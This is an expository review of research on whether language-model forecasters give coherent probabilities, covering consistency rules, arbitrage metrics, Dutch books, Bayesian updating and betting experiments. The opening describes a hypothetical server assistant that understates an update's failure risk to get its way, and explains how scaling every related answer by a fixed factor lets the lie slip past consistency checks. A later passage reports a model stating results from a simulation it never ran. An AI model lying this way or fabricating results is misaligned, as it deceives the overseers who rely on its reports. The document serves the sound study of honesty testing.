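Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency checks could also detect dishonest answers, assuming that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth, but they did not test this. Lawyers use the same idea in cross-examination. An honest witness can answer every question from memory, while a liar has to make each new answer fit the earlier ones.

Suppose an assistant that manages a company's servers has a credence of 0.4 that an update will fail, but wants to install it and states a probability of 0.05. In separate sessions, a tester asks how likely the update is to fail because of a full disk, an incompatible driver or anything else. If the assistant answers these less obvious questions honestly, with 0.2, 0.12 and 0.08, the total of 0.4 exposes the lie. But if it divides every probability of failure by eight, it will answer 0.025, 0.015 and 0.01,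 which add up to exactly 0.05. Because the rule is fixed, the assistant can apply it without remembering the other sessions. The check therefore catches a lie only when the model fails to extend it consistently to the related questions.

Honest mistakes are the other obstacle. Suppose a model lies about 1 in 100 pairs of questions, half of these lies cause a strong violation, and 10.9% of honest pairs do too, which was GPT-4's rate for negation. Among 10,000 pairs, lies would cause 50 violations and honest answers about 1,080, so fewer than 1 violation in 20 would come from a lie. The honest rate would have to fall to about 0.5% for lies to cause half of the violations. A model that consistent might well be good enough at logic to keep its lies consistent too.

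## Forecasts of negated, paraphrased and combined events

Fluri and colleagues reported that GPT-4 strongly violated the negation rule in 10.9% of cases, but that figure depended on the threshold they chose for a strong violation. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) proposed two more principled ways to score discrepancies and applied them to forecasters built on the leading language models of 2024. They also tested whether consistent forecasters are more accurate.

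### Seven rules

Seven of their ten rules concern plain events, and the other three involve conditional probabilities. In the table, P stands for the forecaster's probability, and "A or B" includes the case where both occur.

| Rule | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | If rain tomorrow has a probability of 0.7, no rain has 0.3. |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(B) if A and B are equivalent | A bill is as likely to pass "by 31 May" as "before 1 June". |
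| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 10 cm of snow is no more likely than 5 cm. |
| And | max(P(A) + P(B) − 1, 0) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)) | If rain has 0.7 and wind has 0.6, both together have between 0.3 and 0.6. |
| Or | max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B)) | With the same forecasts, rain or wind has at least 0.7. |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | If both together have 0.4, rain or wind has 0.9. |
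| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | If rain has 0.7 and wind without rain has 0.2, rain or wind has 0.9. |

### Scoring a violation

Fluri and colleagues mostly scored violations by simple differences. Forecasts of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation therefore get the same score as forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01, because both sums miss 1 by 0.1. The second error is more serious. A forecaster who gives 0.89 and 0.01 puts the chance that the event will not happen at 11% in one answer and 1% in the other, so someone buying insurance against that outcome would pay eleven times as much on the first answer as on the second. With 0.5 and 0.6, one price would be only a fifth higher than the other.

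The arbitrage metric of Paleka and colleagues treats the forecaster as a logarithmic market maker, a dealer who quotes a price for each event and changes it as people trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from a to p gains log p − log a if the event occurs and log(1 − p) − log(1 − a) if it does not. The score is the largest profit a trader can guarantee. Each trade moves the price against the trader, so this profit is finite even without the cap on stakes that Andrews and Sarkar needed for their linear program.

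Suppose the forecaster gives a to an event and b to its negation. The trader moves the first price to p and the second to 1 − p, so that they agree. The total profit is then

2 log p − log a − log(1 − b) if the event occurs

2 log(1 − p) − log(1 − a) − log b if it does not

Raising p increases the first amount and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is largest where they are equal. That happens when

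p / (1 − p) = √( a(1 − b) / ((1 − a)b) )

and putting this p back into either line gives

profit = −2 log( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) )

If the forecasts are 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation, the trader moves the event's price to about 0.45. The square roots, √0.20 and √0.30, sum to 0.995, so the profit is −2 log 0.995, or about 0.01. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 give a profit of 0.057, more than five times as much, and forecasts of 0.5 and 0.51 give only 0.0001. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure.

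Their frequentist metric allows for chance errors. Imagine a forecaster that simulates the future n times and reports how often each event occurs. Its forecast of an event with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, so even this sensible forecaster will be slightly inconsistent, and more so for events near 0.5 than for nearly certain ones. The metric therefore divides the discrepancy by its expected size. For negation, the score is

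|a + b − 1| / √( a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) )

with a constant of 0.001 added under the root to avoid division by zero. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 score 0.14, and forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 score 0.30. The limit is 0.129, which a forecaster running 400 simulations would exceed about 1% of the time. The researchers chose 400 so that the two metrics would be about equally strict, and it is not an estimate of how much any real model's answers vary.

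### Writing and checking the questions

The study needed questions that the models could not have seen answered during training. The researchers took 242 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, all resolved between May and August 2024, and had language models write others from news articles published in July and August. Articles mostly report things that happened, so the answer to most of these questions would have been "yes". To correct this, GPT-4o changed names and places, for example turning a question about a Tesla software upgrade into one about Ford. A model with web search then determined the answers, with an error rate below 5%.

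GPT-4o also wrote the negations, paraphrases and combinations. For rules that need two separate events, a model rated 2,000 possible pairs for relevance, and the researchers kept the 200 rated most relevant. This was meant to avoid combining unrelated events, such as a change in SpaceX's value and the size of Sri Lanka's rice harvest. Another model call rejected groups whose questions were not related as intended. Its instructions include the example that even if at least half of the world's population lives in Asia in 2050, Asia may have fewer than 3 billion residents, depending on how many people there are in the world.

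Most forecasters answered 500 groups of questions for each rule, with a separate query for every question. They used versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview, and some were instructed to reason first. The table shows how often three of these forecasters failed by the arbitrage metric. The last column comes from a separate set of questions about events up to 2028.

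| Rule | o1-mini, forecasting sites | o1-mini, news | GPT-4o-mini, news | GPT-4o with reasoning, 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 43% | 49% |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 27% | 37% |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% | 10% | 7% |
| And | 24% | 23% | 20% | 23% |
| Or | 48% | 48% | 13% | 36% |
| And-or | 65% | 57% | 38% | 46% |
| But | 60% | 63% | 75% | 58% |

The consequence rule is easier to satisfy by chance than the negation rule, so its low failure rates do not show that models understand implication better than negation. Two numbers chosen at random would satisfy the consequence rule more than half of the time, but the negation rule less than a fifth of the time, even with the tolerance. Comparing models on the same rule is more informative. On news questions, o1-mini failed more often than GPT-4o-mini on every rule except the But rule, although o1-mini reasons at length and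 GPT-4o-mini answered immediately. Perhaps o1-mini reasoned differently in each session.

### Do consistent forecasters turn out to be right?

Paleka and colleagues compared each forecaster's average violation with its Brier score. They excluded forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 0.5. That left 14 for the questions from forecasting sites and 12 for the news questions. A positive correlation in the table means that the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

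| Rule | Frequentist, sites | Frequentist, news | Arbitrage, sites | Arbitrage, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.67 | −0.13 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | 0.24 | −0.31 | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| And-or | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| But | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| All ten rules | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.49 |

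With so few forecasters, a correlation below about 0.53 for the sites or 0.58 for the news could easily be due to chance. The Or and And-or rules were therefore weak predictors of accuracy on both sets, and negation and paraphrase predicted it on only one. The And and But rules had the strongest correlations of these seven, though one of the conditional rules reached 0.92.

Models that do better on one task also tend to do better on others. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 for the sites and 0.38 for the news. The combined arbitrage score predicted Brier scores only slightly better than MMLU error rates did, while the combined frequentist score was clearly better. Several forecasters shared an underlying model, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of forecasters.

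### Errors that resemble human ones

Research on human judgment suggests why some consistency rules reveal little incoherence. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as a random day in England in 2025 being rainy or cold. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, which psychologists had already tested on people. People's sums average close to zero when they have as many positive terms as negative ones, as in P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B). Sums with one extra positive term come out too high, and sums with two extra come out about twice as far above zero. The models' answers followed the same pattern, with smaller deviations in the larger models.

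Zhu and Griffiths favour an explanation called the Bayesian Sampler. It assumes that a person imagines N cases, counts how many include the event, and then moves the result towards 0.5 because a small sample is unreliable. If p is the underlying probability and β is the strength of the pull towards the middle, the average judgment is

(N × p + β) / (N + 2β)

With N = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8p + 0.1. Suppose the underlying probabilities are 0.2 for A, 0.4 for B, 0.1 for both, 0.5 for at least one and 0.3 for B without A. The judgments are then 0.26, 0.42, 0.18, 0.50 and 0.34. The And-or rule holds, because both sides equal 0.68. The negation rule also holds, because the judgment for "not A" falls from 0.8 to 0.74, which adds up to 1 with the 0.26 for A. The But rule fails, because 0.26 and 0.34 add up to 0.60 instead of 0.50.

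In the extreme case, a forecaster that always answers 0.5 passes the negation and paraphrase checks, as Paleka and colleagues point out. It satisfies every rule in the first table except But. Answers too close to 0.5 are inaccurate but don't break the And-or rule, which may be one reason that rule was such a poor indicator of accuracy.

On this explanation, the incoherent answers come from a coherent set of probabilities. An observer who knew N and β could recover it, for instance by converting a judgment of 0.26 back into 0.2. Incoherent stated probabilities would then not rule out coherent credences. However, the same average pattern would arise if random errors distorted the imagined cases, and Zhu and Griffiths accept that the models' answers fit both accounts. The models could also have learned the pattern from text written by people who make these errors, and then there need not be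 any underlying probabilities to recover.

### Questions that resolve by 2028

To test longer-range forecasts, Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o write 900 questions about events up to 2028, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union. They turned these into 3,000 groups, 300 for each of the ten rules. Nobody knew the answers when the researchers released the set, so a model trained on the questions would not have learned the outcomes from them. A developer could still train a model to be consistent on these questions, so the researchers suggest keeping some questions secret in a future version.

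*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* gives newer results on this set for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, before and after training on forecasting questions. Training reduced the average arbitrage profit on paraphrases from 0.030 to 0.020, compared with 0.014 for GPT-4o. On the consequence rule, the trained model matched GPT-4o's 0.003. Across all ten rules, violations fell by 15% on the arbitrage metric but only 4% on the frequentist metric, so training for accuracy did not make the model much more consistent overall.

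### Results for models of 2025 and 2026

Newer models still break these rules when they answer related questions in separate chats. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and an older Qwen model on 30 sets of questions from ForecastBench. Ten sets tested equivalent wordings, ten tested probabilities that should sum to 1, and ten tested implications. For almost every combination of model and rule, more than half of the sets allowed a Dutch book. When the models answered each whole set in one chat, the overall rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one set in 30 for Gemma. Even a tiny discrepancy allows a Dutch book, so these rates do not show how large the violations were.

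The size of the violations seems to vary by rule. GPT-5.1 was off by about 0.22 on opposites, but Yuan and colleagues found an average violation of only about 0.02 where one event implied another. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) also reports excellent scores for most models on implications and on mutually exclusive outcomes. Its checks compare the probabilities a model gives to the possible outcomes of a single event, and keeping those consistent is probably easier than keeping answers consistent across chats.

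The forecasting company FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* goes further and states that frontier agents rarely fail simple logical checks. It gives no failure rate, and the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 make the claim doubtful as a general rule. But the article rightly notes that logical checks miss some errors. Suppose a forecaster gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. These forecasts satisfy the consequence rule, yet together they imply that if Russia invades any such country, there is about an 88% chance that it will invade Austria.

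FutureSearch has a language model look for such oddities and revise the forecasts, and measures inconsistency by how far the forecasts move. Across nine agents, the rankings by this measure and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.85. The reviewing model moved the forecasts of the most accurate agent, built on Claude Opus 5, by an average of 0.96 percentage points per question, and those of the least accurate, built on Claude Sonnet 5, by 2.04. However, judging that an invasion of Austria is unlikely takes forecasting knowledge, so, unlike with a purely logical check, agents may score well partly because they agree with the reviewing model.

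Random variation especially complicates the paraphrase results. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) found that when locally run models answered an identical prompt twice, the two probabilities differed by 8 to 10 percentage points on average. Near 0.5, a 10-point difference is enough to fail the paraphrase check of Paleka and colleagues, so these models would often fail it even if the wording never changed. A tester therefore has to repeat each wording several times before attributing a difference to the paraphrase.

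*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) made that comparison for factual and mathematical questions, using seven equivalent wordings of each. With the models set to choose their most likely words, repeating the same wording changed whether the answer was correct in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, and changing the wording did so in up to 16.4%. Wording seemed to matter less in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026), where ordinary paraphrases left the measured probabilities largely stable, but reordering the same evidence did not.

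### When two questions are the same

All these failure rates are valid only if the questions in each group are related as intended, and small differences in meaning are easy to miss. For example, the checking instructions of Paleka and colleagues include two questions about an epidemic of meningococcal disease. One defines an epidemic as more than 15 infections per 100,000 people over two weeks, and the other as a disease that infects many people over a short time. A moderate outbreak could count as an epidemic under the second definition alone, so the questions are not equivalent even though they look like paraphrases.

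Forecasting questions also have detailed resolution criteria, which may not match their titles. One question in the study is whether SpaceX will land people on Mars "before 2030", but under its criteria a landing as late as 31 December 2030 counts. A paraphrase based only on the title would therefore set the deadline a year too early.

Exact negations are even harder to write. Another question is whether India will report a successful winter harvest, and under its criteria the answer is "no" if there is too little data. If someone writes the opposite question and copies that clause, too little data will make the answer to both questions "no". A forecaster who puts the chance of this at 10% should then give the two questions probabilities that add up to 0.9, which the negation check would count as a failure. The criteria also define success in two ways, as matching the five-year average and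 as exceeding it by at least 5%, so it is unclear what the negation would be.

The researchers used automatic checks for mismatches of this kind, and they acknowledge that only the newest models of the time could write correct criteria for combined events. Faulty groups could account for much of a low failure rate, such as GPT-4o's 7% on the consequence rule, but they are unlikely to explain rates above 50%.

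Two logically equivalent questions can give a forecaster different evidence. The researchers found that questions written from news articles tend to have the answer "yes", so being asked whether a bill will pass is a reason to think that it will. Suppose a model would give the bill a 50% chance if nobody had asked. It might reasonably answer 55% when asked whether the bill will pass, and 55% when asked in another session whether it will fail. The answers add up to 110%, but a single set of credences could produce both because the model has different evidence in each session. A tester can reduce this problem by telling the model in every session that the question is one of several versions and that its wording was chosen at random.

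## Conditional forecasts and changes of belief on new evidence

A model that receives new evidence between two questions should usually change its forecast, but its earlier probabilities limit how. For example, someone might think a software update has a 60% chance of failing if an alarm goes off the night before. If the alarm then goes off and they learn nothing else, they should put the chance of failure at 60%. We need conditional credences to state and test this requirement, and de Finetti defined these using bets too.

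### The called-off bet

A called-off bet on A given B is a ticket that pays 1 if A and B both occur and nothing if B occurs without A. If B does not occur, the seller refunds the price. An agent's credence in A given B is the price at which it will either buy or sell this ticket.

Let B be the event that a server's disk alarm goes off tonight, and A the event that tomorrow's update fails. Suppose an assistant's prices are 0.5 for B, 0.6 for A given B, and 0.2 for both events together. A bettor buys one ticket on both events from the assistant for 0.2. The bettor also sells the assistant one called-off ticket on A given B for 0.6, and six tenths of a ticket on B for 0.3. The table shows the bettor's profit.

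| Outcome | Ticket on both | Called-off ticket | Six tenths of a ticket on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, update fails | 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Alarm, update works | −0.2 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| No alarm | −0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The assistant pays 0.9 for the two tickets it buys. They return 0.6 whatever happens, plus another 1 if both events occur. The assistant is therefore paying 0.3 for the same payoff that it sells for 0.2. The bettor's profit disappears only if the assistant's price for both events is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If that price were higher, the bettor would profit by reversing all three trades.

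### Rules for conditional forecasts

This requirement is the first of the three conditional rules that Paleka and colleagues used to test forecasters. Their conditional questions can resolve to yes, no or "none", and "none" corresponds to calling off the bet.

| Rule | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(B) × P(A given B) = P(A and B) | If the alarm has 0.5 and failure given the alarm has 0.6, both together have 0.3. |
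| Chained conditional | P(B) × P(A given B) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | If a failure after an alarm has a 0.5 chance of taking the website offline, all three events together have 0.15. |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × (1 − P(B)) | If failure without an alarm has 0.1, failure has 0.35 overall. |

The expected-evidence rule requires a credence to equal the average of the credences that the evidence might lead to, weighted by how likely each is. The assistant may expect to become either more or less worried tonight, but it can't expect to become more worried on average, because then it should be more worried already. The rule can also expose some errors when the assistant hasn't given a probability for an alarm. If it gave failure 0.7 overall, but 0.6 with an alarm and 0.1 without one, its credences would be inconsistent whatever the probability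 of an alarm, because a weighted average of 0.6 and 0.1 can't exceed 0.6.

Yamin and colleagues base a consistency test on a closely related principle, though they accept that a decision maker can sincerely hold beliefs that fail the test.

### Supposing, learning and intervening

The probability of A given B is easy to confuse with the probability of A after learning B. They are equal if B is everything the agent has learned, but it usually learns more than B. If the assistant hears about the alarm from a colleague who only mentions alarms that look serious, its credence in failure should be above 0.6. Learning B can also make a conditional credence useless. The assistant may be 90% confident that if the alarm goes off, it will never find out, but it can't still believe this once it finds out.

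The probability of A if someone were to bring B about is a separate quantity. A full disk sets off the alarm and also makes the update fail, but the alarm itself doesn't cause the failure. So if a technician tests the alarm without checking the disk, the update's chance of failing stays at 0.35. Anyone deciding whether to bring B about needs this probability and would be misled by the figure of 0.6.

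Forecasting questions often leave it unclear which probability the author wants. "If the government raises the minimum wage, will unemployment rise?" could be about the effect of the policy or about the circumstances in which a government would adopt it, which may be when jobs are plentiful. If a model interpreted the alarm question as being about the technician's test, it would answer 0.35. Multiplying this by 0.5 gives about 0.18, which doesn't match a forecast of 0.3 for both events, so the conditional check would count a misunderstanding as incoherence.

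### Bayes' rule and the bet against a plan

Bayes' theorem relates credences that an agent holds at the same time. In terms of odds, it is

odds of A given B = odds of A × P(B given A) / P(B given not A)

The prior odds are the odds of A before the evidence, and the fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly B favours A. The assistant's prior odds of failure are 0.35 / 0.65, or about 0.54. Its credences imply that the alarm goes off before 86% of failed updates and 31% of successful ones, so the likelihood ratio is about 2.8. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 1.5, or a probability of about 0.6.

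Bayes' rule for updating, also called conditionalisation, is a further requirement. When an agent learns B and nothing else, its new credence in A, called the posterior, should equal its old credence in A given B. The theorem does not imply this, because the assistant could have one coherent set of credences on Monday and an unrelated coherent set on Tuesday.

The philosopher David Lewis devised a Dutch book against agents that plan to break the rule, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. Suppose the assistant's price for failure given the alarm is 0.6, but it plans to lower its credence in failure to 0.4 if the alarm goes off. Tonight the bettor sells the assistant a called-off ticket on failure for 0.6 and a fifth of a ticket on the alarm for 0.1. If the alarm doesn't go off, the bettor refunds the 0.6 and keeps the 0.1. If the alarm goes off, the bettor buys back the ticket on failure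 for 0.4 and so gains 0.2, whether or not the update fails. The bettor then pays out 0.2 on the alarm and is again left with 0.1.

The bettor has to know the plan in advance, because a plan to raise the credence to 0.8 would call for the opposite trades, so an agent that changes its mind unpredictably is safe from this Dutch book. But a tester can find out how a language model updates much more easily than how a person does, by giving the evidence to a copy of the model before making any bets. David Christensen has also objected that a bettor can exploit a married couple with different opinions by buying from one and selling to the other, yet nobody concludes that spouses must agree. It is unclear why someone has to agree with their earlier self either. This objection seems stronger for two separate sessions of a language model than for one long conversation.

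### Diabetes records

Researchers test whether a model follows Bayes' rule by eliciting its prior, likelihoods and posterior separately, then checking whether the posterior matches the one implied by the prior and likelihoods. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to seven models, using 767 patient records from a diabetes dataset.

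For each patient, the researchers randomly divided the measurements, such as age, weight and blood glucose, into two groups. They showed the model the first group, and it replied with a single letter, T for diabetic or F for not diabetic. The token probabilities of the two letters gave the model's prior. The model then received the other measurements in a second turn and answered again, which gave its direct posterior. The researchers also elicited how likely the second group of measurements would be if the patient had diabetes and if the patient did not. From these likelihoods and the prior, they calculated the posterior that Bayes' rule requires.

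Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models, came closest to Bayes' rule, with an average squared difference of 0.06 between its direct and calculated posteriors. The other models ranged from 0.11 to 0.25, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was the worst. An average of 0.25 could mean that the two posteriors differed by 50 percentage points for every patient, or that one was 0% and the other 100% for a quarter of the patients and they were identical for the rest. The paper's abstract puts the largest average difference at 30%, which suggests the results were closer to the second case.

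Pal and colleagues also compared the probabilities with the actual diagnoses. For every model except GPT-4o, the direct posterior was less accurate than both the calculated posterior and the prior, even though the model had been given more measurements since stating the prior. The calculated posterior used only the model's own prior and likelihoods, so these contained useful information that the model failed to combine when it answered directly. This suggests that the errors came mainly from the update.

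The design may have made updating harder, because a one-letter answer leaves no room for reasoning and a second question about the same patient may suggest that the first answer was wrong. In another experiment in the same paper, when a user expressed doubt about a model's answer or asked it to reconsider, the models kept their answers only 39% to 69% of the time on average. New measurements don't challenge an answer in this way, but asking about the complete record in a new conversation would show how much the second turn affected the answers.

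Models that followed Bayes' rule more closely also diagnosed diabetes more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.96. However, both scores depend on the direct posterior, so a model with erratic posteriors would do badly on both.

### The Bayesian coherence coefficient

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested the same relation in ordinary text, without asking the model questions. One of their examples begins with a remark about literary styles. The next sentence is the evidence, in which the speaker reports a preference for social observers. The text then ends with "My favourite author is", followed by either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen.

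The researchers measured how much the evidence changed the log of the ratio of the two names' probabilities. They compared this observed update with an expected one, the log of the ratio of the evidence sentence's probabilities after each name. Suppose a model makes Shakespeare four times as likely as Austen without the evidence, and the two equally likely with it. The odds have moved towards Austen by a factor of 4. If the model also makes the evidence sentence eight times as likely after "Jane Austen" as after "William Shakespeare", the odds should have moved by a factor of 8.

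The Bayesian coherence coefficient is the correlation between observed and expected updates, calculated here over 6,460 combinations of names, evidence and opening remarks. It ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model, with 0.14 billion parameters, to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with nearly 15 billion. The coefficient's correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.91. Updates went in the right direction 64% to 76% of the time.

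A correlation does not measure whether the updates are large enough. A model that always moved its log odds a tenth as far as it should would still have a perfect correlation. Imran and colleagues therefore also report the slope of the line relating observed to expected updates, which should be 1. The slope was below 0.5 for every model they list. For the best Qwen model it was 0.48, so evidence that should multiply the odds by 8 would multiply them by only about 2.7.

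Imran and colleagues do not determine the cause of this under-updating. Measurement error could explain part of it. The probability of a whole sentence depends on its wording as well as its meaning, so the expected updates are noisy, and noise in the variable on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line even when the true slope is 1. The slope was also lower for less probable evidence sentences, which would fit this explanation if their probabilities are noisier.

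The finding that larger models do better conflicts with the results of Fluri and colleagues, who found GPT-4 hardly better than GPT-3.5-turbo at satisfying Bayes' rule. Imran and colleagues suspect that scores based on the size of errors penalise models for giving more extreme probabilities. The studies also differ because GPT-4 is a chat assistant that stated its probabilities, whereas the coefficient has been calculated here only for raw text predictors.

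### Repeating the same question

A model's own answers contain no new evidence about the world, so writing them down should not change its probabilities on average. Suppose a model answers the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view, and initially gives option A a probability of 0.6. If it raises that probability to 0.7 after writing A and lowers it to 0.45 after writing something else, the average is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.6, the same as before. If the new values were 0.8 and 0.6, the average would rise to 0.72. A process without such a drift is called a martingale. This requirement applies the expected-evidence rule to the model's own next answer.

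*Are Large Language Models Bayesian?* reports violations of this property in three experiments on artificial tasks. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested it on ordinary multiple-choice questions, where they could calculate each option's probability exactly. When Llama 3.1 8B answered a common-sense question repeatedly, its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting with five independently generated answers in the prompt removed most of the drift.

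Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the model reaches a coherent state, though they acknowledge that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for a martingale. They suggest that the earlier answers summarize the model's uncertainty, which the model then reproduces. This copying would also explain the stability if the model had no settled belief about the question, because a model can continue a list in the same proportions regardless of what the answers mean. The drift is ambiguous too, since an instruction to keep answering may lead a model to vary its answers. It is therefore unclear whether the initial or the settled probabilities better measure the model's credence.

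### Whether the prior, the likelihoods or the update is at fault

Researchers can find out which of a model's mismatched numbers is wrong by comparing each with the truth, as in the diabetes study. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They measured how far models' updates were from those required by Bayes' rule, using several procedures for incorporating evidence. Some procedures gave nearly Bayesian results, and others seemed to follow a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often performed better than exact Bayesian calculation, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong.

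Violating Bayes' rule can make a model's forecast more accurate if it keeps the model from counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a model assigns a 50% probability to a patient being ill, and each of two positive tests multiplies the odds of illness by nine. If the model treats the tests as independent, Bayes' rule gives odds of 81 to 1, or a probability of about 99%. If the second test only repeats the first, the odds should be 9 to 1, or 90%. A model that answers 90% because it discounts the second test, without having a probability for the overlap, would violate Bayes' rule by its own likelihoods but still be right. In such a case, the posterior it gives directly may be a better guide to what it believes than the likelihoods it reports.

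Simple settings make it easier to separate poor priors from poor updating. For sequences of biased coin flips, *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) traces most deviations to poor priors and finds that models broadly follow Bayes' rule once they see enough flips. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (Zhang, 2025) also reports poor priors, and finds that models update in an orderly way but give too little weight to older evidence. If each observation lost a tenth of its weight at every step, ten observations would count as about six and a half. Such discounting makes sense only if the coin might have changed in the meantime. In poker, *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* (Ilanyan and Jain) reports both faults in Llama 3.1 70B. The model neglected the base rates of different hands, and its beliefs were closer to those justified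 by the cards alone than to those justified by the cards and the opponent's actions together.

To test updating alone, Filbry and colleagues wrote prompts that described invented protein classes and gave the prior probability of each class and the exact distributions behind every experiment's results. Without reasoning, five models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 from 2026, moved far from the correct posterior after a few experiments. The probability they gave the true class ended more than 30 percentage points below the one given by a program that followed Bayes' rule and chose its own experiments.

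Reasoning nearly eliminated these errors. When the newer models used it, they reconstructed the likelihoods and applied Bayes' rule correctly, apart from occasional arithmetic mistakes. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly but reported results from a simulation it had not run. When it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and did as well as the Bayesian program.

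Newer models therefore update better mainly when they can reason, at least on problems that someone has specified. For a single patient or a geopolitical forecast, the model has to estimate the likelihoods itself, and any error in them would carry into the posterior even if the calculation were perfect. The models also improved in a game of twenty questions, where the standard was Bayes' rule applied to their own likelihoods. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B was mostly consistent over up to ten questions about an unknown animal. But *AGM-Bench*, which tests the revision of logical beliefs instead of probabilities, found that the older reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were better than ordinary chat models at a single revision but deteriorated faster over repeated ones.

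Reasoning also complicates the test itself. Smolin and Wilder elicited beliefs from copies of a model that shared the first part of their reasoning, and found that the beliefs changed meaningfully as the reasoning went on. Bayes' rule doesn't account for such changes, because it assumes an agent that has already worked out everything its evidence implies. If a model starts at 0.3, reaches 0.5 by reasoning and then reads new evidence, a researcher who uses 0.3 as the prior will attribute the effect of the reasoning to the evidence.

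## Whether models bet on the probabilities they state

If a model acts on the probabilities it states, it should buy a ticket at 0.45 on an event it gives a 60% chance. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on bets of this kind in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, a later version of the paper with the diabetes experiment. The models often took the side of the bet that would lose money on average if their own probabilities were right.

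### Betting on Metaculus questions

The researchers took 366 Metaculus questions that opened after the models' training data ended and had at least 100 forecasters each. One was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic will have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They obtained each model's probability in two ways, from the token probabilities of a one-letter reply (T or F) and as a number that the model wrote after analysing the question. They then gave the model $100 and the current Metaculus probability as the market price. They instructed it to form its own estimate, compare this with the price, and place a bet that maximised either linear or logarithmic utility.

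Suppose a model states a probability of 0.60 for the revenue question, where "yes" had a price of 0.454. Each dollar on "yes" returns 0.60 / 0.454 = $1.32 on average, so under linear utility the model should stake all $100. Under logarithmic utility, losing everything would be infinitely bad, so it should stake less. If p is its credence, m the price and f the fraction of its capital that it stakes on "yes", its expected utility is, up to a constant,

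p × log(1 − f + f/m) + (1 − p) × log(1 − f)

which is highest when

f = (p − m) / (1 − m)

This rule is called the Kelly criterion. Here it gives 0.146 / 0.546 = 0.267, a stake of $26.70. If the model had stated 0.30, "no" would be underpriced, and the same formula applied to "no" would give a stake of $33.90.

Pal and colleagues measured how far each bet was from the optimal one. For example, a $10 bet on "no" is $36.70 away from an optimal bet of $26.70 on "yes". Under logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the optimum on average than if the models had never bet, and also further than if they had treated every question as a coin toss. No model chose the side favoured by its own probability more than 79% of the time in any condition, and the GPT models chose the other side more often than not.

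The models could mostly handle the calculation when the probability was obvious. In a control experiment, they bet on whether a fair coin would land heads, at a price of 0.25 or 0.75. GPT-4o and both Gemini 2.5 models made exactly the right bet every time. GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small always chose the right side but missed the logarithmic stake by $8 to $21. Llama 3.1 8B also chose the right side but made larger errors in the stake. Only Gemma 2 9B sometimes bet on the wrong side.

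Each model's choices of which side to bet on under linear and logarithmic utility had a correlation of about 90%, so something stable other than the stated probability determined them. It could be a different credence that the model forms when it has to bet, or it could be a fixed habit. The published betting prompt contains a single worked example, in which the bettor's probability is ten points above the market's and the correct bet is on "yes". A model that imitated this example would bet on "yes" under both utility functions, whatever it believed. Looking for a price at which the model switches sides on each question could distinguish the two explanations, since a model with the habit would never switch.

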